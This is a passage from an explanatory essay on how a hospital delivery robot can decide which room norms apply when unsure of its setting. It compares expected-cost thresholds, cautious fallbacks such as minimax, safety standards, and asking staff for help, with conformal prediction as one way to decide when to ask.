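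That arrangement suits a personal computer, which interrupts its own owner, but a delivery robot has no information about who is behind the door. Elkan's framework lets costs vary from case to case, so the hospital could survey former patients and set higher error costs for wards where people are often undressed. But any single figure is an average, and a woman who takes off her headscarf only in private may lose far more from a running camera than the average patient does.

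It may be easier to rank errors by harm than to put a number on each one. For a test of language models, Lei, Yang and colleagues (*UtilityBench*, 2026) needed to estimate how much harm a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions would do. AI judges saw four questions at a time and picked the one where an error would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned the picks into a scale, and people checked a selection.

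Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, also use comparisons, in a route planner for simulated supermarkets, restaurants and hospitals. They argue that when a language model scores each hazard separately, the scores tend towards caution and barely differ. They instead have the model judge which of two places the robot should avoid more, and whether each is worth a detour. These judgments rank the places, which is enough to choose a route, but the expected-cost rule also needs to know how many times worse one error is than another. A robot that knows only that an intrusion is worse than a wait can't work out whether its threshold should be 40% or 4%.

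The ratio also depends on the task. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), the same robot paths received different scores for different tasks. The slowest speed scored close to zero when the robot was fetching a fire extinguisher, but its score dropped less when the robot was recording who was in the office. A cost of 1 for waiting at a door can therefore apply only to routine parcel deliveries.

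### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the true chance of a patient's room is still 15%, but the robot estimates it at 2%. It calculates an expected cost of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 for following office norms and 0.98 for following patient's-room norms, so it drives in. The true expected cost is 3.0 for driving in and 0.85 for waiting. The robot has applied the rule correctly but behaves like one that ignores costs, and the expected cost in its log is less than a seventh of the true one.

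The opposite error does less damage. If the true chance is 2% and the robot reports 15%, it waits and loses 0.98 points on average, when driving in would have lost 0.4. The error adds 0.58 points to its loss per door, compared with 2.15 for the overconfident robot.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a general version of this for a system that must either act or hand the decision to a person. A constant bias in the probabilities shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. A robot that always puts the probability of a patient's room 13 percentage points too low would in effect use a threshold of 17.8% instead of 4.8%. The language models they tested overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

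Engineers can fix some of this by moving the threshold and leaving the probabilities as they are. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers gives probabilities that are too extreme but usually ranks cases in the right order. Engineers can therefore collect examples of doors whose true setting they know, and find the reported probability at which one door in 21 leads to a patient's room. If that value is 0.5%, the robot should switch at 0.5%. This works only if doors with different true chances of leading to a patient's room also get different reported probabilities.

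A robot can also become overconfident by moving. Suppose it learned in a corridor where 10% of the doors led to patients' rooms, and now works in one where half do. Elkan derives a correction for such a change, which is simplest in odds:

`new odds = reported odds × (odds of a patient's room in the new corridor ÷ odds in the old one)`

A 2% probability of a patient's room means odds of 2 to 98. The odds of a patient's room were 1 to 9 in the old corridor and are 1 to 1 in the new one, so the robot should multiply its odds by nine, which gives a probability of about 15.5%. Without this correction, a robot whose probabilities were accurate in the old corridor makes almost exactly the mistake in the example above. The correction assumes that offices and patients' rooms look the same in both corridors and that only their proportions differ. The hospital can get the proportions from its building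 plan.

Sometimes nobody can justify a single probability for a setting. The Dempster-Shafer intervals that Sarathy and colleagues use for norms require no prior probabilities, and a robot could use them for settings too. If the engineers can say only that the chance of a patient's room lies between 2% and 15%, the range includes the threshold, so the rule doesn't determine what the robot should do. The robot can still compare the worst cases. Waiting is at most 0.58 points worse than the better choice, while driving in can be up to 2.15 points worse.

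### Leaving the weighing to a language model

A vision-language model that chooses the robot's actions may have to do this weighing itself. Yamin and colleagues tested how well six small language models do so in text. Hospitals might use models of this size because they can run on local hardware, which keeps the data in the building. The researchers first asked the models for a probability, such as the chance that a student would drop out, and then gave them the same facts along with the costs of each mistake.

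When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Stating the costs of error also shifted the probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond random variation, although the facts were the same. A robot with a threshold of 4.8% could not use an estimate that shifts by 20 percentage points at the mention of privacy. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5–8% of decisions in three of the larger models.

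The evidence on bigger models is mixed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several frontier models almost never declined to answer, even when extreme penalties for errors made declining the best choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B declined more often when it was less confident, though it gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight.

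A model that answers more questions correctly doesn't necessarily make better decisions either. In Lei and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, and the older GPT-5 answered 61%. But GPT-5.6 Sol also answered more questions that it should have declined, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 when the scoring weighted each error by its penalty. None of these tests involved recognising a room.

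A fairly simple remedy is to do the arithmetic outside the model. Elkan recommends training a classifier as usual, then using its probabilities to calculate the decision separately. A robot could ask its model how likely each setting is, without mentioning what is at stake, and use a few lines of code to multiply those probabilities by the costs of error. Training can also help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to write out the expected-cost calculation, and it then chose correctly in almost every case, including in a field it had not trained on. But the prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. When the researchers left that figure out, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

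### Whether every room becomes a sickroom

With a threshold of 4.8%, the robot would wait every time at doors like the one in the example, and 85 times in 100 it would wait unnecessarily. A threshold this low may seem to make the robot a nuisance that whispers and waits at every office in the building.

However, the threshold applies to the probability after the robot has looked and listened, and ordinary clues can lower that probability quickly. Suppose the robot hears a desk telephone ring, which is four times as likely in an office as in a patient's room. The chance that it is in a patient's room falls from 15% to 4.2%, so the robot can follow office norms.

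*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a car that has to judge whether it is in an emergency. The car starts with a 12.5% probability that it is, and it prefers different outcomes in an emergency than in normal traffic. Without a siren, it stays behind the solid line. A single siren raises the probability to 50% by Bayes' rule, and the car crosses the line to let the emergency vehicle pass, even though other drivers honk. The researchers chose the preferences to produce this behaviour, so the simulation shows that an unlikely setting need not dominate the car's decision, but it doesn't show how often one would in practice.

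If the staff still find the waiting intolerable, the hospital has probably set the cost of a needless wait too low. If that cost is 4 points instead of 1, and an intrusion still costs 20, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 20) ≈ 16.7%, and the robot drives in at 15%. But the table doesn't account for costs that build up. One needless wait hardly matters, but after the fiftieth the staff may stop using the robot. Designers therefore need to count needless waits as well as intrusions. Similarly, Endo and colleagues record how often a route planner crosses places it must never cross, such as a spot where an infant is on the floor, and how often it takes a needless detour.

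The objection is harder to answer for settings that are rare and very costly to misread. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as needless caution, the threshold is about 0.1%. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below that, engineers would need about 3,000 similar-looking doors with no such case among them. For a threshold of 4.8%, 62 doors would be enough. The expected cost also includes only the settings on the robot's list, so a bathroom that nobody listed adds nothing to it, however bad it would be to film there. Designers can add an entry for "somewhere else", but they would have to guess its probability and cost.

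## Falling back on cautious norms

The expected-cost rule requires reliable probabilities, but for rare settings there may be too few cases to check them. The hospital can instead set a cautious fallback, which is behaviour chosen in advance for whenever the robot is unsure of its setting. For example, the robot might stay outside the door, speak in a low voice and point its camera at the floor.

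### The case for deciding in advance

The robot that estimated a 2% chance that the room was a patient's, when the real chance was 15%, drove in. A fallback rule to wait at every doubtful door would have kept it outside, because the rule doesn't depend on the estimate. Distrust of probabilities is also a reason for using minimax, one of the main rules for choosing a fallback. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that the statistician Abraham Wald studied minimax because he was concerned about how to specify probabilities before seeing any data.

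The hospital can also inspect a fallback before the robot starts work. A head nurse can read a page of instructions, object to one of them, and watch the robot carry out the rest at a few dozen doors. An expected-cost rule is harder to inspect, because the robot's action at each door depends on a probability it calculates when it arrives. For this kind of testing, BSI, the British standards body, offers a technical report with methods for testing how reliable a personal care robot's autonomous decisions are.

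A fallback also makes the robot predictable. The proposal for *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 3*, a planned standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), argues that jerky, unpredictable movements make people anxious and erode their trust. The argument is about steering, but a robot that waits at one door and drives in at the next is unpredictable in much the same way if both doors look the same to a nurse.

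The case for falling back on cautious norms is incomplete without a way to decide when to do so. If the robot falls back whenever it is less than 90% sure of its best guess, it still needs a reliable probability. A robot that is wrongly 98% sure it is in an office will never fall back. The hospital could instead have the robot fall back at every door unless the building map or the delivery order identifies the setting. Caution would then be the robot's ordinary behaviour, and the hospital would have to accept the drawbacks each time.

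### Three rules that sound equally cautious

Designers who agree on caution can still choose different fallbacks. Under a shared-permissions rule, the robot does only what every plausible setting permits. If P(s) is the set of actions that setting s permits, the robot may choose from

`P(s₁) ∩ P(s₂) ∩ … ∩ P(sₙ)`

The designers need a list of settings and their norms for this, but no costs.

Minimax does use costs. It takes the worst cost of each norm set and picks the norm set for which that figure is smallest:

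`best norm set = the N that minimises max over s of cost(N, s)`

Minimax regret compares each norm set with the best the robot could have done in the same setting. The gap is the regret, and the rule picks the norm set with the smallest worst regret:

`regret(N, s) = cost(N, s) − lowest cost of any available option in s`

Suppose the robot at the half-open door must consider a third possibility, that staff are clearing the corridor for an emergency and a bed is about to come through. The figures for how bad each outcome would be are again invented.

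| | Office | Patient's room | Corridor being cleared | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office norms | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Patient's-room norms | 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Halting | 3 | 3 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

In the emergency, office norms do the least harm because the robot drives through the door and out of the way. Under patient's-room norms, it waits by the door. If it halts instead of following either set of norms, it stays in the corridor with its brakes on.

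Minimax picks office norms, which have a worst cost of 20, and minimax regret picks patient's-room norms, which have a worst regret of 15. Halting ranks last under both rules. Its cost is also higher than that of patient's-room norms in every column, so on these figures the robot never has a reason to halt.

The two rules give different answers because the robot loses 10 points in the emergency whatever it does. If we subtract those 10 points from every figure in the corridor column, the largest loss under patient's-room norms falls to 15, and minimax selects those norms too.

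It is strange for a cautious rule to recommend driving in on a patient. If the chances are 84% for an office, 15% for a patient's room and 1% for an emergency, following office norms loses 3.1 points on average and following patient's-room norms loses 1.09. Under minimax, the robot still follows office norms, to protect against the 1% case. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic", and *Econometrics For Decision Making* adds that someone who uses it to make a decision based on a trial may end up ignoring the trial data, whatever they are. The robot would similarly ignore evidence. A ringing desk telephone makes an office more likely but doesn't rule out the other two settings, so the worst possible losses stay the same.

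### Options the robot never uses

The table has no row for the emergency corridor's own norms. Suppose programmers add one, under which the robot sounds an alarm, asks people to stand aside and leaves the corridor quickly. It scores 8 in an office, 30 in a patient's room and 0 in the emergency. Neither rule selects it, because its score in a patient's room is too high. But the lowest possible score in the corridor is now 0 instead of 10, so the worst regret for patient's-room norms rises from 15 to 25. The worst regret for office norms stays at 20, so minimax regret now selects office norms instead.

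Minimax regret therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option nobody picks should not change the choice among the others. Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), such violations are very widespread under minimax regret. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who is indifferent between three of her four actions, but prefers one of the remaining two once one of the three is removed. Rules that rank options by their worst expected result don't have this problem. In the hospital, a software update that adds norms for another wing could change what the robot does at doors the head nurse has already checked.

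*Econometrics For Decision Making* defends minimax regret, partly by using Amartya Sen's argument that obeying such axioms isn't valuable in itself. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives designers a more useful answer with a weaker condition. If the original list of options already contains a best one for every possible state of the world, adding more options should not change the choice among the original ones. The hospital can make sure the list contains those best options by giving the robot every setting's own norms before it chooses a fallback.

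Adding every setting's own norms to the table also removes the disagreement with minimax. A robot that follows the right norms for its setting makes no error, so its error cost is 0. The lowest figure in each column is therefore 0, and regret equals cost. The two rules can disagree only if the robot lacks the right norms for some setting, as it did for the emergency corridor.

Giving every setting the same probability is not neutral, because the result depends on how the engineers divide up the settings. With the original three rows, the costs add up to 30 for office norms and 26 for patient's-room norms, so the robot waits. If the engineers instead list fires and cardiac arrests as two emergencies with identical costs, the totals become 40 and 51, and the robot drives in, even though the hospital is the same. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) rejects equal probabilities for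 a similar reason, using the example of an investor who changes a decision on learning that there is no life on Mars. The review also rejects minimax regret, but finds a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst result. Here that rule picks office norms as long as the worst result has any weight, since both norm sets have a best cost of 0. Mathematicians have compared such rules by their axioms since Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), and which rule comes out best still depends on the axioms chosen.

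### Why "the strictest norms" may not exist

A designer might prefer to tell the robot to follow the strictest norms that could apply, rather than weigh the consequences of each possible mistake. This would be easy if norms only forbade things, because the robot could obey the bans of every plausible setting at once.

But norms also require actions, and a duty to do something is a ban on leaving it out. In the notation for norms used earlier,

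`O_C A = F_C (not A)`

If one setting requires an action and another forbids it, no behaviour satisfies the norms of both, so there is no strictest set of norms to follow. Ayub and Wagner give the example of talking, which is forbidden in a library and obligatory at a party.

The same conflict can arise in the hospital. The rules for a patient's room forbid alert sounds, but the rules for an emergency might require the robot to sound a tone whenever it moves, so that staff running with a bed can hear it. If the robot is unsure which rules apply, moving silently may violate its duty to warn staff, and sounding the tone may wake a patient.

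Silence can break lesser duties as well, such as the nurse-assistant robot's duty to announce itself. A reception robot that says nothing to a visitor is rude. Francis and colleagues point out that restaurants train staff to call "corner" as they enter a blind corner, and suggest that robots could announce their intentions in the same way. A robot that follows the building's strictest noise rule and stays quiet at a blind corner is more likely to run into somebody.

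Waiting can also cause problems when everyone does it. Francis and colleagues want robots to be proactive as well, and give the example of a four-way junction where several cars can be considerably delayed if every driver acts conservatively. Two delivery robots with the same fallback could meet at a lift and each wait for the other to go first. A designer who tests the fallback on one robot at a time would miss this.

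A robot that fell back only on the norms everyday scenes share would lose duties in particular, because those scenes share far fewer duties than bans. It would seldom do anything outrageous, but it would often fail to do what people expected of it.

### How quickly permissions run out

The shared-permissions rule avoids the contradiction because it is based only on what the robot may do. Its weakness is that each setting on the list can only remove permitted actions. The table below applies the rule to five actions at the half-open door, using invented norms for the emergency.

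| May the robot... | Office | Patient's room | Corridor being cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive in after one knock? | Yes | No | Yes |
| film past the doorway? | Yes | No | Yes |
| use an ordinary voice? | Yes | No | Yes |
| wait at the door? | Yes | Yes | No |
| use a low voice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an office, the robot may do all five actions. If the room could also be a patient's, it may do only two of them. If people could also be clearing the corridor for an emergency, the robot may only speak in a low voice, which does not help the people with the bed.

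The survey by Sarathy and colleagues gives a rough idea of how fast the set of permitted actions shrinks across everyday places. If each further setting independently permitted 66% of a robot's actions, the survey's average for actions from other scenes, 44% would remain after two further settings, 29% after three and 13% after five. The real decline is probably slower, because some actions are acceptable nearly everywhere, but a single strict place, such as a library, can still rule out many actions. Even silence may be ruled out, since only listening and walking never drew a "no" in Pepper's small table of permissions.

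### Shorter lists, ranked duties and a fallback for each site

Defenders of fallbacks can reply that a robot only needs to consider the settings it could plausibly be in. A hospital robot will not be on a jogging path, and at any given door its map can rule out most of the building. Removing the emergency from the cost table leaves patient's-room norms with a worst cost and a worst regret of 1, so minimax and minimax regret both pick them. The shared-permissions rule leaves the robot waiting and speaking quietly, which is nearly the same behaviour.

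This is a good reply, but it still depends on probability. Whoever decides that an emergency is too unlikely to be "plausible" has judged its probability, and once it is off the list, the robot gives it no weight at all. But people make that judgement beforehand, using the hospital's records, and others can check it much more easily than an estimate the robot makes at the door.

Designers can deal with conflicts between norms by ranking duties that protect people above manners, so the warning tone takes priority over quiet. This ranking has to apply only when the robot detects signs of an emergency, such as an alarm or people running. Otherwise, the robot will sound its tone outside every patient's room in case there is an emergency.

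*How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (World Economic Forum, 2025) criticises a simpler ranking, now the usual default in public places, under which robots always give way to people except when they cross roads as pedestrians. A robot carrying emergency supplies for a cardiac patient may not be able to wait, and a robotic guide dog needs some priority to keep its user safe. The article also warns that under any ranking by duty, a logistics company could program its robots to exaggerate how urgent their cargo is, so somebody would have to verify such claims.

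The third reply is to write a separate fallback for each kind of site. The robot can often tell from its map that it is at a door in a ward corridor, even when it can't tell what is happening there. For such doors, the hospital might choose an action that belongs to none of the norm sets, such as pulling back against the wall, silently and with the camera down. Suppose the penalty for this is 2 points in an office, because the parcel is late, 2 in a patient's room, and 12 in an emergency, because the team has to steer the bed around the robot. Its worst penalty is then 12. Its worst regret is 2 with the original three rows and 12 if the emergency norms are added. Minimax and minimax regret both select it, with or without the emergency norms.

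With the earlier probabilities of 84%, 15% and 1%, pulling back loses 2.1 points on average, compared with 1.09 for following patient's-room norms. The hospital would therefore give up about one extra point per door to guard against the emergency. If the chance of a patient's room stays at 15%, pulling back is the better fallback only when the chance of an emergency is above about 8%. That chance is high for an ordinary ward but perhaps not for the corridor outside an emergency department, which is a reason to write different fallbacks for the two.

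ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) allows for site-specific rules of this kind. This overview of robots that work among bystanders, in places such as pavements, airports and hospitals, defines a "TripPlan" as an electronic message that gives a robot the schedule, map and rules for one trip. It also defines a "shy distance", the minimum distance from bystanders that a robot must try to keep. An authority sets this distance, which can vary with what the robot is doing. For example, a robot may pass another robot at half the shy distance, but may have to stay three shy distances behind a person it is following.

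### What safety standards treat as a default state

Robot makers already build in a default for when something goes wrong, usually a stop. The draft of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines a "protective stop" as an interruption that allows "a cessation of motion for safeguarding" and keeps the program logic so that the robot can restart. The definition covers only movement, so a robot that halts in a patient's doorway with its camera running has made a proper protective stop. Because the stop keeps the program logic and doesn't itself make the robot reassess its setting, the robot may restart with the same wrong label for that setting.

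Stopping is a sensible default for avoiding collisions, since a stationary robot can't run anyone over, but it is a poor default in the emergency corridor. Robotaxis have stopped where emergency crews needed to pass. The standards make some allowance for where a robot stops. For example, BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide to the standard for personal care robots, says a robot carrying a passenger should stop where the passenger can safely get off.

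That standard, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), addresses misreading most closely in its clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions. In a newsletter on standards, euRobotics (2017) called its instructions on such decisions unique in machinery safety. According to the BSI guide, manufacturers must make wrong decisions less likely and limit the risk that they hurt anyone. The guide also notes that the standard doesn't cover ethical issues. A robot that drives in on an undressed patient without touching her has made a wrong decision, but the standard mainly addresses other kinds of harm.

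The planned replacement, ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, which could apply to the camera. It also has clauses on mental stress and on moving a robot in an emergency. Its scope is still "limited primarily to human safety" and excludes robots for military or public-force use. None of its clause headings refers to manners or to kinds of social situation. ISO lists a later version as a final draft in the approval phase.

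Standards for social behaviour are further off. The 2024 overview of robots among bystanders says the robots need behavioural "rules of the road", but it is a technical report that introduces a series and describes the other parts as under development. One part covers how a robot plans its journey and anticipates risks along its route, and its drafters want to make robots' movements easier to interpret. It is an approved project, and ISO says a working group has prepared a draft. *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 7* would cover behaviour on pathways shared with people, but it was listed only as a proposal for a new project, which ISO received in May 2024.

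## Asking a person

A robot with a cautious fallback stays outside any door it is unsure about, even when a passing nurse could tell it within seconds what is behind the door. The robot could instead make a clarification request, a question that settles what the setting is or what the robot may do there. Asking takes a little of the nurse's time but can keep the robot from intruding on a patient or waiting needlessly outside an office.

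The best argument for asking is that people on the spot know things the robot can't see. A nurse knows that a doctor's office has served as an examination room since Monday, or that the man in bed four has just come back from surgery. People can also name a setting that the robot has no category for.

A robot can work out many norms from one answer about its setting. If the nurse says that the door leads to a patient's room, the robot knows how to knock, how loudly to speak, where to point its camera and how long to wait. Pepper, which asked about its actions one at a time, would have needed six questions to fill one column of its table. If a robot asks only "May I come in?", it learns nothing about where to point its camera, but people can answer without knowing how the hospital classifies its rooms, and their answer holds even if the robot's norms for that room are wrong.

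### What an answer is worth

At the half-open door, the robot loses 20 points if it follows office norms in a patient's room and 1 point if it makes the opposite mistake. Suppose it loses 0.5 points for asking the nurse, to account for her time and the delay, and she is always right. The robot then follows the correct norms in either setting and loses only the 0.5 points for asking.

| | Expected cost if the chance of a patient's room is p | At 15% |
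|---|---|---|
| Follow office norms | 20p | 3.0 |
| Follow patient's-room norms | 1 − p | 0.85 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If p is the chance that the robot is in a patient's room, asking beats following office norms when 20p is more than 0.5, that is, when p is above 2.5%. Asking beats following patient's-room norms when 1 − p is more than 0.5, that is, when p is below 50%. The robot should therefore ask whenever p is between 2.5% and 50%. At 15%, each question saves 0.35 points compared with the best the robot could do without asking.

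A robot that assigns a 60% probability to being in a patient's room and 40% to being in an office is very unsure of its setting, but it should not ask. If it follows patient's-room norms, it loses only 0.4 points on average, which is less than the penalty for asking. An answer is most useful when the probability of a patient's room is about 4.8%, because the two sets of norms are then equally good. At that probability, an answer saves 0.95 points before the penalty is subtracted, so asking is never worthwhile if the penalty is larger than that.

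People also make mistakes. If the nurse is right 90% of the time in both kinds of room, the robot's total at 15% has three parts:

- the question: 0.5
- she says "office" and it is a patient's room: 0.15 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.3
- she says "patient's room" and it is an office: 0.85 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.085

The sum is 0.885, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.85 from following patient's-room norms without asking. At this door, asking reduces the expected loss only if answers are right at least 91% of the time. If the robot chooses each action separately, which lowered its expected loss to 0.66, answers must be right about 96% of the time for asking to help.

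Most of the damage comes from people wrongly sending the robot in. If the nurse never made that mistake but still mistook one office in ten for a patient's room, the total would be 0.585, and asking would be worthwhile again.

The robot may also get no answer. It then loses 0.5 points and still has to follow patient's-room norms. Even if every answer is correct, asking at 15% is worthwhile only if somebody replies more than 59% of the time, which is doubtful in a ward corridor at 3 a.m.

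*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people succeeded in helping a robot. Some people wrote requests for help on the robot's behalf, and others received those requests in an online game where they had to steer a robot, connect its parts or fetch an object. Helpers who could see the relevant labels or controls succeeded in 76.2% of trials, compared with 47.9% for those who couldn't. Requests written by language models narrowed the gap, to 73.9% against 57.5%, though the researchers collected these results separately. Naming a room is much easier than repairing a robot, so a nurse would probably do better than either group. But a visitor in the corridor lacks the nurse's information, and better wording can make up for only part of that.

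In the repair task, uninformed helpers did better when a request both named a part and described what it looked like. This suggests that the delivery robot should ask "Is anyone in bed or being examined in there?" instead of "Is this a patient's room?"

### The option of not deciding

Engineers call a classifier's freedom to withhold a decision the reject option. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for using it, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for two categories. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and withholding a decision carries a penalty of c, which must be less than 0.5, the system should withhold its decision whenever the probability of one category is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that range is 20% to 80%.

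At the hospital door the two errors have different costs, so the range isn't symmetrical. If k is the price of a question, the rule becomes

`ask if k/20 < p < 1 − k`

With k at 0.5, this gives a range of 2.5% to 50%. If k is only 0.1, the robot should ask whenever the probability is between 0.5% and 90%.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the robot only needs to know which side of each limit the probability falls on, not its exact value, and they train classifiers to determine only that. The hospital could use one detector for whether a room is more than 2.5% likely to be a patient's room and another for whether it is more than 50% likely. The robot would drive in if the probability was below both limits, follow patient's-room norms if it was above both, and ask if it was between them.

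Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system withholds a decision at each threshold. Engineers could therefore estimate how often a robot misreads a room without checking any rooms, but only if its probabilities are accurate. The rule for when to ask also depends on accurate probabilities, since a robot that wrongly puts the chance that it is in a patient's room at 2% won't ask.

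The rule also doesn't cover every reason for doubt. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity, where the evidence fits several categories, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. The half-open door is ambiguous, and more training pictures won't help, because the feet and the coat on the chair fit both rooms. A bathroom missing from the robot's list of places is novel. Designers can catch novel cases by putting a separate filter in front of the classifier, like Pepper's test for unfamiliar places.

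### Prediction sets

Robots that plan with language models often use a method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person for help. The model lists every option that is still plausible, and if there is more than one, the robot asks. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one of their examples, a robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

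In the KnowNo system, a language model proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the researchers adjust for errors using examples with known answers.

The hospital could do the same with settings. It collects 99 doors, finds out what is behind each, and notes the score that the robot gave to the true setting. If the list should contain the truth at 90% of doors, the hospital ranks the 99 scores from high to low and takes the 90th, say 0.12. From then on, the robot lists every setting that scores at least 0.12. At a door with 0.85 for an office and 0.15 for a patient's room, both settings make the list and the robot asks. At a door with 0.93 and 0.07, only the office does, so the robot drives in. For new doors of the same kind,

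`P(the true setting is on the list) ≥ 90%`

The guarantee holds even if the robot's scores are poor, since poor scores lead to longer lists and more questions. But it weights all errors equally. If the score of 0.07 in the example is an accurate probability, the robot loses 1.4 points on average by driving in, and it should have asked. Worse, if only 8 doors in 100 lead to patients' rooms, the robot could leave the true setting off the list at all eight and still meet the 90% guarantee. The hospital can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for patients' rooms, for instance one that puts "patient's room" on the list for 99% of them. That would take at least 99 known patients' rooms.

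Ren and colleagues' robots often asked for help. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A robot in an office kitchen completed 76% of its tasks and asked in 67% of them. When the researchers replaced its language model, Google's PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, the planner still met its target but asked in 86% of cases.

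The guarantee holds only if the text that describes the scene to the language model is correct and the person answers truthfully. If the description calls a patient's room an office, the correct behaviour may not be on the list.

### Later systems that ask for help

A trip past many doors needs more than a guarantee for each door. If the list is right at each of ten doors 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it is right at all ten only about 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore took the lowest score the correct option received anywhere on a trip as the score for the whole trip. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, extend this idea to routes of varying length, for programs that follow walking directions through scanned buildings. One of these programs, which reached its goal on 71.2% of routes by itself, did better the more often it asked:

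| The program asks if its list has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| more than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| more than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Raising the ask rate from zero to about a third added 20 percentage points, and doubling it after that added fewer than eight more. The helper was a simulator that had access to the whole map and never made a mistake, so these figures are an upper limit on what human helpers could achieve.

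The whole-route guarantee also weakened in unfamiliar buildings. When Feliren and colleagues set the threshold in buildings from the training data and tested it in new ones, five of the six combinations of program and dataset fell short of the target. A hospital that opens a new wing should therefore collect new examples of doors there.

Other recent work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model to produce shorter lists. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model first work out what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is, because poor scores lead to long lists and needless questions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. It bases the threshold for asking on whether the robot completes whole tasks, since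 slight uncertainty early on can decide how a task ends.

Short lists are also risky. The robot arm in *DROM* (2026) had to match each request to one of its skills. Of 50 requests that needed several skills in a row, 10 produced a list with a single entry, and the system treated these as certain even though the correct answer was not among its options. An unlisted bathroom could mislead the delivery robot in the same way, although a fifth option like the one in KnowNo might help. *INSIGHT* (2025) treats conformal prediction mainly as a baseline. It trains a separate detector that uses signs of uncertainty in the model's output to recognise when a robot needs help. This works best when people have labelled the training examples in detail.

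### When a question sounds like consent

A robot's question can do harm as well as take time. If somebody tells a robot to punch the student and it asks which student, it sounds willing to punch one of them. Robots could ask such a question and then refuse the order once they had the answer, because their software resolved ambiguities in a command before it checked whether the command was acceptable.

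Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested whether a robot's clarifying question changes what people consider permissible. They asked 47 people online to imagine two computers that were important laboratory equipment and a robot with some ethical training. People rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left or the right one. After this exchange, their ratings rose from 2.4 to 3.8, and their estimates of what the robot would consider permissible rose from 3.1 to 4.6.

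The study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice could have changed the ratings. In *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, Jackson and Williams (2018) repeated the study with 60 people and added a control group, in which the person told the robot to inspect the computer and the robot asked the same left-or-right question. Ratings of how permissible it was to destroy a computer rose much more in the group that had read about destroying one. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, was about 9,400 for people's view of the robot and 107 for their own view of the act.

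A year later, Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of a real Pepper robot. One group saw a man tell the robot to inspect the computer, and the second saw him tell it to knock the computer over. Both measures rose by about one standard deviation more in the second group. This is a large effect, although the plausible range is about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

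These two controlled experiments can't separate the effect of the robot's question from that of the command before it. Someone who hears a colleague order a robot to knock over a computer may conclude that the computer is broken. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the command alone could have raised the ratings.

### Checking each reading before asking

The remedy in Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, is to change the order of the steps. The robot first lists everything the command could mean. It then simulates each reading in a copy of its model of the world and checks whether it would have to do something forbidden, reach a forbidden state or attempt something it can't do. What it says next depends on how many readings pass:

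- If none passes, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.
- If one passes, it says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and starts.
- If several pass, it asks the person to choose among those only.

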